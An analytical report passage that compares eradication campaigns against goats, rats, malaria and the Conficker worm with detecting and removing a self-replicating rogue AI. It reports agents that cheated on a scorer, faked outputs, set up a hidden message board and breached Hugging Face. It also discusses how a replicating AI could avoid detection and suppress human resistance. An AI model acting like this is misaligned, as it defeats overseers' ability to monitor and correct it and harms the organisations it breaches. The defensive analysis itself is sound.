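The 2026 count shows how quickly polio cases can rise. The worldwide total had fallen to six in 2021, and *Polio Global update* (2026) gives only 18 for 2026 up to 11 August. But Afghanistan alone had reported 50 by early November, according to Herriman's *Polio* (2026), and Herriman's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* brings the total for the two countries to at least 61. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), while Pakistan's laboratory has linked some of its cases to Afghanistan, so the virus is probably crossing the border in both directions.

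Because nobody can tell which children carry the virus, the campaign has to vaccinate all of them. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) says the country's December vaccination round will target more than 45 million children under five. That is about 4.5 million for each known case that year.

### A replicator that stays quiet

For a digital replicator, θ is the share of copies that an infected machine makes before defenders flag it and cut it off. The population shrinks only if the average machine makes fewer than one copy before then. Defenders would have about 4.3 days per machine to do this with the three-day doubling time used earlier. They would have 54 minutes at the pace of the test in which one agent set up three copies in succession, and would have had 12 seconds against the Slammer worm.

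A virus can't choose its θ, although selection can favour strains that people notice less. An agent that plans could decide to stay quiet, as human attackers already do. In 2020, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, a network-management program made by the company SolarWinds. The code lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation before it made any outside connection. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and nobody raised the alarm between March and December, when the security firm FireEye found the code while investigating a theft of its own tools. All the copies had gone out by then, so θ was effectively 100%.

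An AI model should be much harder to hide than a few thousand lines of code, because it has to move a large file, run on expensive processors and draw power, and someone has to pay for any machines it rents. Each of these leaves a trace, but the traces are less reliable for detecting the model than they seem.

Sending the 54-gigabyte model from the previous section over a network would take a day at five megabits a second, about the rate of a streamed high-definition film. Many homes receive that much data but few send it, so an upload of that size from a home would look odd to an internet provider that checked. On a company's servers, the same upload might be mistaken for a backup.

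Processor load and power use are better clues for large models. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, draws up to 700 watts, and owners tend to notice when somebody else is using one. But in 2018 the security company RedLock found that intruders mining cryptocurrency in Tesla's cloud account had kept processor use low to avoid attention. A group of cheap television boxes would be even harder to spot, since hardly anyone monitors them.

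Heavy processor use wouldn't give away an AI that rented its servers, because paying customers are expected to keep their processors busy. But renting leaves a payment record and often requires an identity check. An AI could get around these with stolen accounts or a human accomplice, though investigators could find those too. A text-only worm like the one Zhang and colleagues built would leave few of these traces, though it might slightly increase its victim's bill.

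Staying quiet also slows growth. An agent that limits itself to a tenth of a machine's capacity will copy itself roughly a tenth as fast, so it will make more copies before detection only if it stays hidden more than ten times as long. That might be worthwhile on a neglected device but not on a busy company server. Slow growth might still be acceptable for an AI whose main goal was survival.

The most capable models should therefore be the easiest to detect, and small ones on neglected devices the hardest. This is mildly reassuring, but it assumes someone is looking for them. Internet providers, cloud companies and banks each see part of the evidence, and no one is responsible for putting it together.

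### How long the Hugging Face agents went unnoticed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of how quickly people notice AI agents acting outside their authorised limits. Unauthorised behaviour spread from agent to agent, and OpenAI took a long time to stop it. However, the agents were not full replicators, because they did not copy their own weights.

OpenAI's technical report dates the start to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note on an internal file server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and left their own notes, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access around that time.

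On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board running the next day.

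*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in the transcripts. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the new board's first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used the board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

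Hugging Face was the first to notice the agents, which were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. It removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. AI also helped its staff work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, although the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because it looked like an attack. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

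When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. Three days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual requests involving login credentials. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that its own investigation had found the same storage account. Tracing the attack from victim back to source, as contact tracers do with an infection, took about a day once people had started looking.

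OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar timeline. The alert that ended the episode came 68 days after the first note, and for most of that time someone at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. The agents' behaviour did produce symptoms, including an alert and a server crash, but the people who handled the crash did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May. Fraser and colleagues count delay towards θ, so by their definition the silent share was still close to 100%.

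OpenAI ended the episode by stopping the tests, removing the accounts and access the agents had created, and locking away the weights. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the model family responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version still running with little traffic. Finding the last few members of a population is expensive in any campaign, but OpenAI missed this version even though it was on the company's own servers and does not seem to have been hiding.

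That last point limits what we can learn about a stealthy AI from the 68 days. The agents falsified records, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained fake command outputs, but the agents were testing ways to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". An AI trying to stay hidden would probably have avoided crashing the server.

OpenAI would probably also catch the same behaviour sooner now. It says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, though such claims are easy to make about an attack one has already studied. The system would not help against a copy running on someone else's machine, because OpenAI could not read the copy's reasoning.

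### Resistance that nobody can see

An AI trying to subdue humanity could easily find most people, because they live at registered addresses, carry phones and need food every day. It would be much harder to find out which of them were willing to resist.

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure or fear. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they join.

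Ten people might each join a protest only when a certain share of the group is already protesting, with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which makes 10%, and nobody follows. If the second person then becomes slightly angrier and their threshold drops from 20% to 10%, they join too. That makes 20%, which is enough for the third person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Secret police who counted protesters would have seen only one until the government lost control.

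East Germany came close to running this experiment. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. In June 1989 it estimated that opposition groups had about 2,500 active members. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Of East Germans polled afterwards, 76% said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

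Secret dissent resembles a symptomless infection, except that a silent carrier of polio infects other people, while a dissenter who tells nobody doesn't persuade anybody. Hiding protects dissenters but also keeps them from learning how many others agree with them. A regime can therefore hold resistance down for decades by arresting the few who speak up, as East Germany did, but it can't easily learn how close it is to the point where arrests stop working.

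An AI might learn more than the Stasi did. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that a simple statistical model could use people's Facebook likes to tell Democrats from Republicans with about 85% accuracy. An AI with access to private messages could presumably do much better. But it would be looking for something rarer than a party preference. Suppose 1% of a population of a million would fight, and a test correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of non-fighters. It would correctly flag 9,500 people and wrongly flag 49,500. Arresting everyone it flagged might also create new fighters among their friends and relatives. Thresholds are also harder to measure than opinions, because people may not know what they would do until they see what others are doing.

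However, the AI may not need to know people's private opinions if it only wants to prevent organised resistance. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left up much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. The AI could do the same, because people who plan something together have to communicate, and anyone who controls the phones and the internet is well placed to notice.

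Resistance groups in occupied Europe during the Second World War used couriers and small cells whose members knew only a few others. This hid much of their recruitment, but the groups could grow only as fast as members found new people they trusted.

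## Finding and removing the last survivors

The members of a population that nobody can find matter most at the end of a campaign, when they are the only ones left. By then each removal also costs far more than it did at the start. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009) describes one of the largest island campaigns, in which hunters removed more than 79,000 goats in under four and a half years for about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats cost $2.0 million to remove, or $2,000 each, while the others had cost about $50 each. The team then spent another $467,064 searching for remaining goats, but there were none.

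### The last thousand goats

Much of the increase is simple arithmetic. Suppose a team of hunters has a 1% chance of finding each goat on a given day. It finds about 100 a day when there are 10,000 goats and one a day when there are 100, but its wages and fuel cost the same per day. The cost per goat therefore doubles each time the number of goats halves. Getting from 1,000 goats to 100 costs about as much as getting from 10,000 to 1,000.

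Removing the last 1,000 goats on Santiago took only a third of the money, whereas this rule predicts about 60%. This may be partly because hunters can shoot only so many animals a day, even in a dense herd, so the early goats cost more to remove than the rule predicts. The team also changed its methods as the goats became scarce.

The most important change was the use of Judas goats, described in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011). Hunters catch a goat, fit it with a radio collar and release it. Goats are social, so it seeks out others. The hunters follow the signal, shoot its companions and leave it alive to find more. The most effective were "Mata Hari" goats, sterilised females given hormones that kept them in heat for months, so that males came looking for them.

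*Galápagos Monday* (Hughes, 2012) reports that hunters on Santiago used 213 Judas goats and killed 1,174 others with their help between June 2004 and November 2005. Those were only about 1.5% of the goats on the island, but they were the ones that ordinary hunting had missed. A year later, hunters with dogs searched the whole island again and found only Judas goats. On Isabela, the next and much larger island, hunters in helicopters checked more than 700 Judas goats a total of 5,470 times and shot 3,439 goats that were with them.

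Even with this method, the last goats on Santiago cost over $10,000 each to remove, while most of the earlier ones had cost between $10 and $100.

### One rat on nine hectares

Hunters can know where an animal is and still fail to catch it. In November 2004 James Russell, a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, released a single radio-collared Norway rat on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free New Zealand island of 9.5 hectares. Live Science's *World's Most Elusive Rat Dead After 18-Week Chase* reported that the rat explored for about four weeks before settling down. For the next four weeks it avoided every snap trap, live trap and waxed device the researchers set. After ten weeks they lost the collar's signal.

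Droppings with the same DNA then turned up on Otata, another rat-free island 400 metres away across open water. The researchers trapped the rat there 18 weeks after its release, using several detection and trapping methods at once. The University of Auckland concluded that the usual methods for eradicating dense populations of rats are unlikely to work on small numbers.

But this rat was unusually hard to catch. *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats* (Russell, Beaven and colleagues, 2008) describes how researchers released more male rats, one at a time, on three islands. Of the 13 rats released successfully, counting the first, they caught about half within two weeks. Without the first rat, the capture times fitted a constant daily chance of capture. When the chance is constant, hunters catch most animals quickly, but a few evade capture for months through luck alone.

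Luck played a part, but the rats were probably also avoiding the traps themselves and not the bait, since they readily ate peanut butter smeared on tree trunks. A lone rat also has all the island's food to itself and little reason to take risks. One gained a third of its body weight in seven weeks. Another moved into a building, where it was still avoiding extra traps when its collar failed two months later. Permanent traps, already in place when a rat arrived, did better than those the researchers set afterwards, perhaps because everything on the island was equally new to the rat when it landed.

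### Searching and finding nothing

One sighting shows that a pest is still present, but, as Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, point out, no single observation can show that it has gone. Searchers have to infer absence from repeated failure to find anything. *Invasive species eradication* (2023) does this with Bayes' theorem. If *P* is the probability of absence before a search and *S* is the chance that the search would find a survivor if there were one, the probability of absence after an empty search is

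*P* ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *S*))

If searchers start with a 50% probability that no animals remain, and each search would find a survivor 80% of the time, one empty search raises that probability to 83%, a second to 96% and a third to 99%. If each search would find a survivor only 20% of the time, three empty searches raise it to 66%. These figures assume that searchers never report an animal that isn't there.

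The calculation also assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding a survivor. This overstates how confident repeated searches should make us if the same survivor avoids the same trap every time, or if it lives somewhere that nobody searches. Suppose one copy of a rogue AI, if it still exists, is equally likely to be on any computer, and investigators can inspect 90% of them. If they start out 50% confident that it is gone, finding nothing can raise their confidence to at most 91%, however often they search those same machines.

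Russell and colleagues could measure how well their searches worked because they knew how many rats they had released. Defenders could likewise plant harmless copies of an AI on a network and count how many other defenders found. But they would learn little about their chances of finding a copy that was trying to hide, unless the planted copies tried equally hard.

Searching also has to continue after success. In 2009, three years after officials declared Santiago free of goats, someone put six back. Because the national park was still monitoring the island, it found and removed them for only $32,393, including the cost of monitoring.

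### Why clean-up of Conficker stalled

A search for malicious software can avoid some of these costs, because a program that recognises a worm on one computer can check a million others for almost nothing. But the history of the Conficker worm shows that finding the copies may not be enough.

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, just after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Every day the worm used a formula to generate 250 web addresses, and infected machines tried to reach their controllers through them. The controllers needed to register only one of these addresses, so a group of companies and researchers had to work out the same list and register or block every address, every day. Two lapses by the group in March 2009 let the controllers update part of the network to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group still kept most of the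 machines away from their controllers, who eventually abandoned them.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm after six years of cleanup. Defenders could see most of these machines because they had put their own servers at the addresses the worm tried to contact, so a typical infected machine appeared in their records about once a day. Even so, the number of infections in the median country fell by only 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

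The worm slowed the clean-up by switching off Windows updates and antivirus software and blocking security companies' websites. But the larger problem was that the people who could see the infections did not own the machines. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to warn owners through their internet providers and help remove the worm. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries had cleaned up faster than others. They suspect that some providers ignored the warnings because nobody controlled the worm any longer. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

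In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which means that its victims were less likely than other people to replace their computers. Some of the remaining machines may have been forgotten equipment with no regular user. The clean-up had left the machines with inattentive owners, much as trapping leaves the wary rats.

A rogue AI that was doing damage would give owners and providers more reason to act than the abandoned Conficker worm did. But that reason might fade once the AI seemed beaten, and the neglected machines would still be vulnerable. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet (a network of hijacked computers), also appeared in the Conficker records, though the overlap fell to 6% when researchers compared the two day by day. The slow clean-up of Conficker also reduced infections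 only because the worm had almost stopped spreading. A clean-up at that pace would make no visible difference against software that doubled every three days.

### Whether a remnant grows back

If copies keep spreading at a constant rate, as in the basic growth equation, any remnant will grow back once removal stops. With a doubling time of three days, one copy becomes about a million in two months. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) instead considers the case where AI agents help one another, so a small group may be unable to sustain itself.

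They count only active AI systems that can help to add more, so stored copies that nobody is running are left out. First, suppose the agents work alone. In each round, which lasts a time τ on average, every agent makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and each success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out because they run out of money, lose access to their machines or get shut down. The population changes at the rate

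τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

This has the same form as the basic equation. Whatever its size, the population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is smaller. For example, if each success adds one agent and 20% of agents drop out in each round, the population grows only if agents succeed more than 20% of the time.

Now suppose that all *N* agents work together on one attempt per round. It succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and success adds κ*N* agents, as it might if the group found a way into a large number of machines at once. The equation becomes

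τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, but the success rate now depends on the size of the group.

To estimate how it depends on size, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible steps. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths to explore, and it solves a fixed fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. A larger group can share out the paths and search deeper. If the useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, then

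*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

Here *N*₀ is a group size that somebody has tested, *p*₀ is its success rate and β is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the group multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β). If *b* stands for the break-even rate μ/κ, the population stops shrinking and starts growing at the size

*N*crit = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *b*))^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory has tested 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The break-even rate is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. Dividing 0.90 by 0.80 gives 1.125. Raising that to the power 1/0.035, or about 28.6, gives 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents. The table shows what happens above and below the threshold if each success doubles the group (κ = 1) and 20% of agents drop out per round.

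| Agents | Success rate | Expected change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +8% |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 Allee and his colleague Bowen showed that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

The example is mainly a warning about large deployments. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would conclude that they could not sustain a population, yet 500 of the same agents could. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but Crawley and Tanaka note that its published results on security tasks cover at most 16 agents. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually and measure the success rate at each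 size.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured a real threshold, and the figure of 463 is only an illustration. It is very sensitive to the collaboration gain, which Crawley and Tanaka fitted to published results from a test in which groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit known software flaws. The fitted values ran from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With everything else in the example unchanged, the threshold would be about 1,780 agents at the lower value and 88 at the higher one. Each fit rests on only three group sizes, and the test did not add agents to a population.

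The model also assumes that the same fraction of agents drops out whatever the population's size. A larger population might lose a larger fraction because it is easier to notice, or a smaller one because it overwhelms the people hunting it. And the model assumes that machines, stolen passwords and other resources never become scarce, which is reasonable for a small remnant but not for a population that has already taken over most of the machines within its reach.

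Agents may also cooperate less efficiently than in the basic version. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, the threshold in one of the paper's variants rises to 1,714 agents. If a shared bottleneck limits how much work the group can do, the threshold is about 550, but no population grows if the collaboration gain is below 0.026. If agents in large groups hinder each other, only groups of between 761 and 2,610 agents grow.

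### What a threshold would mean for a campaign

A threshold would help people remove a rogue AI, because they wouldn't have to find every copy. In the example, they could reduce the population to 400 copies and expect those copies to dwindle, slowly at first and then faster as the group lost the benefit of its size.

Below the threshold, the campaigners would not have to hunt for the last copy, but they would have to keep up the pressure until it was gone, because the threshold depends partly on their own efforts. If they relaxed and losses fell from 20% to 10% a round, the break-even rate would also fall to 10%, and the threshold would drop from 463 agents to 16. A remnant of 100 that had been shrinking would then start to grow. Raising losses only slightly, to 25%, would lift the threshold to about 2,900.

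A copy that could succeed alone more often than the break-even rate would face no threshold, because it could restart the population by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 81% success rate in Palisade's tests. If a replicator matched that rate on real machines and added one copy per success, its population would keep growing unless more than 81% of its copies disappeared between attempts.

The assumption that each success adds agents in proportion to the group's size is also doubtful for a remnant. A lone copy that got into a large company's cloud account might start hundreds of others in an afternoon. The group would then go from far below the threshold to above it in one step, which is impossible for goats. The equation also describes averages, so a few survivors that should die out on average will sometimes recover by chance.

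Animals provide some evidence that population thresholds exist, but not that campaigners can rely on them. According to *The spread of non‐native species* (2025), a population below its threshold can die out even where conditions are otherwise good. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, simulated an attempt to create one for stoats on Resolution Island in New Zealand. They started with the 6 to 12 animals that trapping might leave and added decoys whose scent drew stoats away from potential mates. Even under the best conditions, the decoys improved the odds of eradication only modestly, and the threshold appeared only at very low densities.

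Stoats are hard to eradicate partly because a female carries dormant embryos for most of the year, so she can reach an empty island alone and give birth to as many as 13 young. An AI that brings its own weights and can set itself up without help would be more like her than like one of Crawley and Tanaka's agents.

### When only a few people are left

Nobody seems to have measured a threshold for scattered humans. For reproduction alone, it can't be very high. By 1800, ten years after mutineers from the *Bounty* and their Tahitian companions settled Pitcairn Island, violence and illness had left one man, about ten women and some twenty children. By 1856 there were more than 190 islanders. But they had fertile land and nobody was hunting them. Their recovery also took half a century, too slow to affect a campaign that lasts a few years.

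A resistance movement can recover much faster. In December 1956 Fidel Castro landed in Cuba with 81 other fighters. The army killed, captured or scattered most of them within days, and only about twenty regrouped in the mountains. The government fell two years later. One of the survivors, Che Guevara, tried a similar campaign in Bolivia in 1966 with about fifty fighters. Hardly any local people joined them, and the army destroyed the group within a year.

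The group that failed was more than twice as large as the one that succeeded, so size alone did not decide the outcome. Castro's group could draw recruits, money and weapons from an underground network in the cities. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, κ was much higher in Cuba. If that is typical, an AI trying to keep resistance from regrowing would face a greater threat from potential recruits than from the survivors.

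### How cooperation exposes survivors

Survivors that need one another's help have to make contact, and this can expose them. Judas goats worked because their contact with other goats led hunters to the others. Conficker had the same weakness, because infected machines exposed their presence each time they contacted their controllers.

Police have used a similar method on people. Starting in 2018, the FBI secretly ran ANOM, which supplied encrypted phones to criminals. Users bought around 12,000 phones and recommended them to associates, while police read some 27 million messages. In June 2021, police forces around the world announced more than 800 arrests. An AI that controlled the phone network would not need to persuade people to buy a special phone.

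People in hiding can avoid the phone network by using couriers, as the wartime resistance groups did, but pursuers can follow a courier to them. Osama bin Laden relied on couriers, and his house in Pakistan had no phone line or internet connection. He stayed hidden for years, until the CIA identified one of his couriers and followed the man to the house in 2010.

Defenders who had a rogue AI's weights could also make a Judas copy, by running the model under supervision and waiting for other copies to contact it. This decoy would reason much as the other copies did, whereas a human informant has to pretend. The other copies could protect themselves by accepting messages only from agents with a secret key, though defenders who captured a running copy might get the key as well. The copies could also hide their messages in ordinary internet traffic, but they could then exchange less information.

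Copies that stopped communicating altogether would be harder to trace but would lose the benefit of working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 100 cooperating agents succeed 16% of the time. Their formula gives less than 1% for a single agent, though that is outside the range for which they derived it. If each success added one agent, a silent population would shrink unless it lost less than 1% of its agents each round. Losses might stay that low on neglected machines like those where Conficker survived for years.

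## Adaptation by selection, learning and planning

The calculations so far have mostly treated the target as fixed. But a method that removes enough of a population in the first month may fail in the tenth if the survivors have become harder to find or kill. People who doubt that anyone could eradicate a rogue AI often rely on this point, assuming that a campaign succeeds only if it improves faster than its target adapts.

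A target can adapt through selection, learning or planning. In selection, the campaign removes the members it can reach, and the few that survive because they happened to differ leave most of the descendants. The population changes, although no individual does. In learning, individuals change what they do after an attack, and others copy the change. A target that plans works out what the attacker is likely to do and changes beforehand. The target therefore loses much of its population when it adapts by selection and some members when it adapts by learning, but it may lose none if it plans well.

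The premise is too strong as it stands, because a campaign can keep the same method if the target can't change what the method attacks, or if the work is over quickly. In the 1970s vaccinators were still protecting people with a relative of the virus that Edward Jenner had used in 1796, and smallpox had never evolved a way around the vaccine. Island managers usually finish poisoning before the rats can evolve or learn much. A campaign that meets neither condition has to keep improving its method.

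### Resistance in the malaria campaign

Suppose one mosquito in a million can survive an insecticide that kills 90% of the others in every generation. The ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes then rises tenfold each generation, and after six generations about half of them are resistant. If the insecticide kills 99%, this takes three generations. A more effective insecticide therefore makes resistance spread faster, unless it kills the whole population first.

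Whether it can do that depends partly on population size and on how rare resistance is. If one animal in a million is resistant, an island with 10,000 rats has about a 1% chance of having even one resistant rat. Ten billion mosquitoes would include about 10,000 resistant ones. If the campaign added a second, unrelated insecticide, only one mosquito in a trillion might survive both, and the chance that the ten billion included one would again be about 1%.

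The World Health Organization's malaria campaign of 1955–69 relied on a single method, spraying the walls of houses, mostly with DDT, to kill the mosquitoes that rested there. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the planners dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and at first saw no need for malaria drugs either. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had already appeared in Greece in 1951. Supporters of the campaign treated this as a reason to hurry, before the world lost its best weapon against malaria, but hurrying made sense only if the campaign could finish quickly.

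A programme in Nigeria began using the insecticide dieldrin in 1954, and resistant mosquitoes appeared after only 18 months, or perhaps 20 to 40 generations. According to *Evolution of the Insecticide Target Rdl in African Anopheles*, a single mutation was responsible. Dieldrin went out of use in the 1970s, but the resistance has persisted in wild mosquitoes for more than 40 years, so a population doesn't necessarily lose a defence once the attack stops.

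Other mosquitoes survived because they avoided the poison. *Successful malaria elimination strategies require interventions that target changing vector behaviours* explains that DDT favoured mosquitoes that fed outdoors and did not rest on indoor walls. Late in the campaign, these mosquitoes were keeping malaria going in many "problem areas", although DDT would still have killed them on contact.

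Researchers disagree about how far resistance explains the campaign's failure. *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* finds little evidence that resistance was responsible in Africa, though the campaign left out much of the continent. *The Global Health System* lists resistance as a cause alongside tired donors and local opposition. Malaria returned to Sri Lanka in a large epidemic in the late 1960s. *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* reports a belief that DDT resistance contributed "in a big way", even though officials did not detect it until 1969. Nájera and colleagues stress that the surveillance system had failed to react to four years of clear deterioration. Both explanations may be right, since a slow surveillance system is also likely to miss resistance.

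The malaria eradication campaign adapted badly. Its planners assumed that they knew all they needed to, treated further research as unnecessary and tried to stop local staff from departing from the central plan. They preferred new recruits to experienced malariologists who might want to change the plan. They did not recognise until the mid-1960s that mosquitoes were avoiding the sprayed walls. Resistance had taken 18 months to appear in Nigeria, but the World Health Assembly did not accept a return from eradication to control until 1969, 14 years into the campaign. By then the campaign was also short of money, because the United States, which had supplied more than 85% of its special fund, had stopped contributing in 1963.

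### Hiding without intent

Selection can also make a target harder to find. Rice farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. As Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* explains, this gradually produced a weed that looks like rice. Ordinary barnyard grass has red stems and sprawls along the ground, but the mimic has green stems and grows upright. Genetic evidence suggests it emerged about 1,000 years ago in the Yangtze basin, when farmers there may have begun weeding more intensively.

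The disguise works only against people who weed by eye. The mimic has never become widespread in the main rice region of the United States, and Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, suspects this is because farmers there rely on machines. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, by the team that grew more than 800 samples of the weed in a test paddy, asks whether herbicides are now making the weed look less like rice. A campaign that changes how it searches may therefore make an old disguise useless, but it will start selecting for a new one.

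Malaria parasites have evolved to escape a test in much less time. The most common rapid test in Africa detects a protein called HRP2, and some parasites have lost the gene for it. A patient who carries them can test negative and go untreated, which gives these parasites longer to spread. For *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021), Feleke, Reichert and colleagues surveyed 12,572 people at health facilities near Ethiopia's borders. They estimated that the test would miss 9.7% of *P. falciparum* infections because of the missing gene, and 14.9% in the northern region of Tigray. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests when this share exceeds 5%.

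The test probably did not create these parasites. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that they were circulating before the test was widely used. But Feleke and colleagues found genetic signs that the version without HRP2 had recently spread from a single origin, as would happen if the test favoured it. In Fraser's terms, testing and treating patients was gradually raising the silent share, θ.

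Software can evolve to hide in the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random mutations. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

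Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They appeared dead during the test and copied themselves faster once it was over.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the organisms' improvement but did not stop it, because some evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that skipped such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the improvement by measuring copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

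These programs had no awareness of being tested. Security companies have a similar problem when they run suspicious software in an isolated machine, because some malicious programs check whether they are in one and do nothing if they are. A human programmer usually added that check, but Ofria's experiment shows that repeated testing can produce the same behaviour without anyone programming it.

### What sperm whales learned

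Learning can spread a defence among animals within a single generation. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell, in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, studied the logbooks of nineteenth-century American whalers in the North Pacific. The logs covered 77,749 days at sea, and crews saw sperm whales on 2,405 of them. In the first few years after whalers reached a region, the number of whales they harpooned per day of sightings fell by about 58%, then levelled off. In the first condition, this means that the removal rate *h* fell by more than half for the same number of encounters.

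Greater skill among the first whalers to arrive does not seem to explain the decline, because when the same ships hunted in other oceans, the early arrivals took 0.80 whales per day of sightings and the later ones 0.77. Nor is the decline fully explained by whalers killing the most vulnerable whales first. For that to fit the data, 2.2% of whales had to be so vulnerable that whalers harpooned every one they met, while the rest had only a 1.6% chance of being hit. Even then, the predicted decline was less steep than the real one.

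Whitehead and colleagues also tested whether each family unit of whales learned only from its own encounters. They estimated that whalers sighted a given group about once every nine years. At that rate, half of the units would have met whalers after about six years, which is too slow to fit the data. But two units often travel together for a week or two. If both behaved like experienced whales whenever either had met whalers before, half of the groups would behave that way after about three years. This model accounted for 40% of the variation in the data, compared with 28% each for the models based on learning within units and on the loss of vulnerable whales.

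This is good evidence for social learning but not proof. The logbooks recorded harpoonings but not whether whales learned from one another, and Whitehead and colleagues accept that a combination of the other explanations might also produce a steep decline. Whalers did describe whales fleeing upwind, warning one another and attacking boats. Sperm whales often gather at the surface to fight off killer whales, which would have made them easier to harpoon from a rowing boat, so abandoning this defence may have been the most useful change.

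Animals that learn from one another can also pass on habits that have stopped working. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* describes a killer whale population that has declined because it keeps to a traditional diet of Chinook salmon, although other prey is available. The malaria planners similarly trained a new generation of staff in one approved method.

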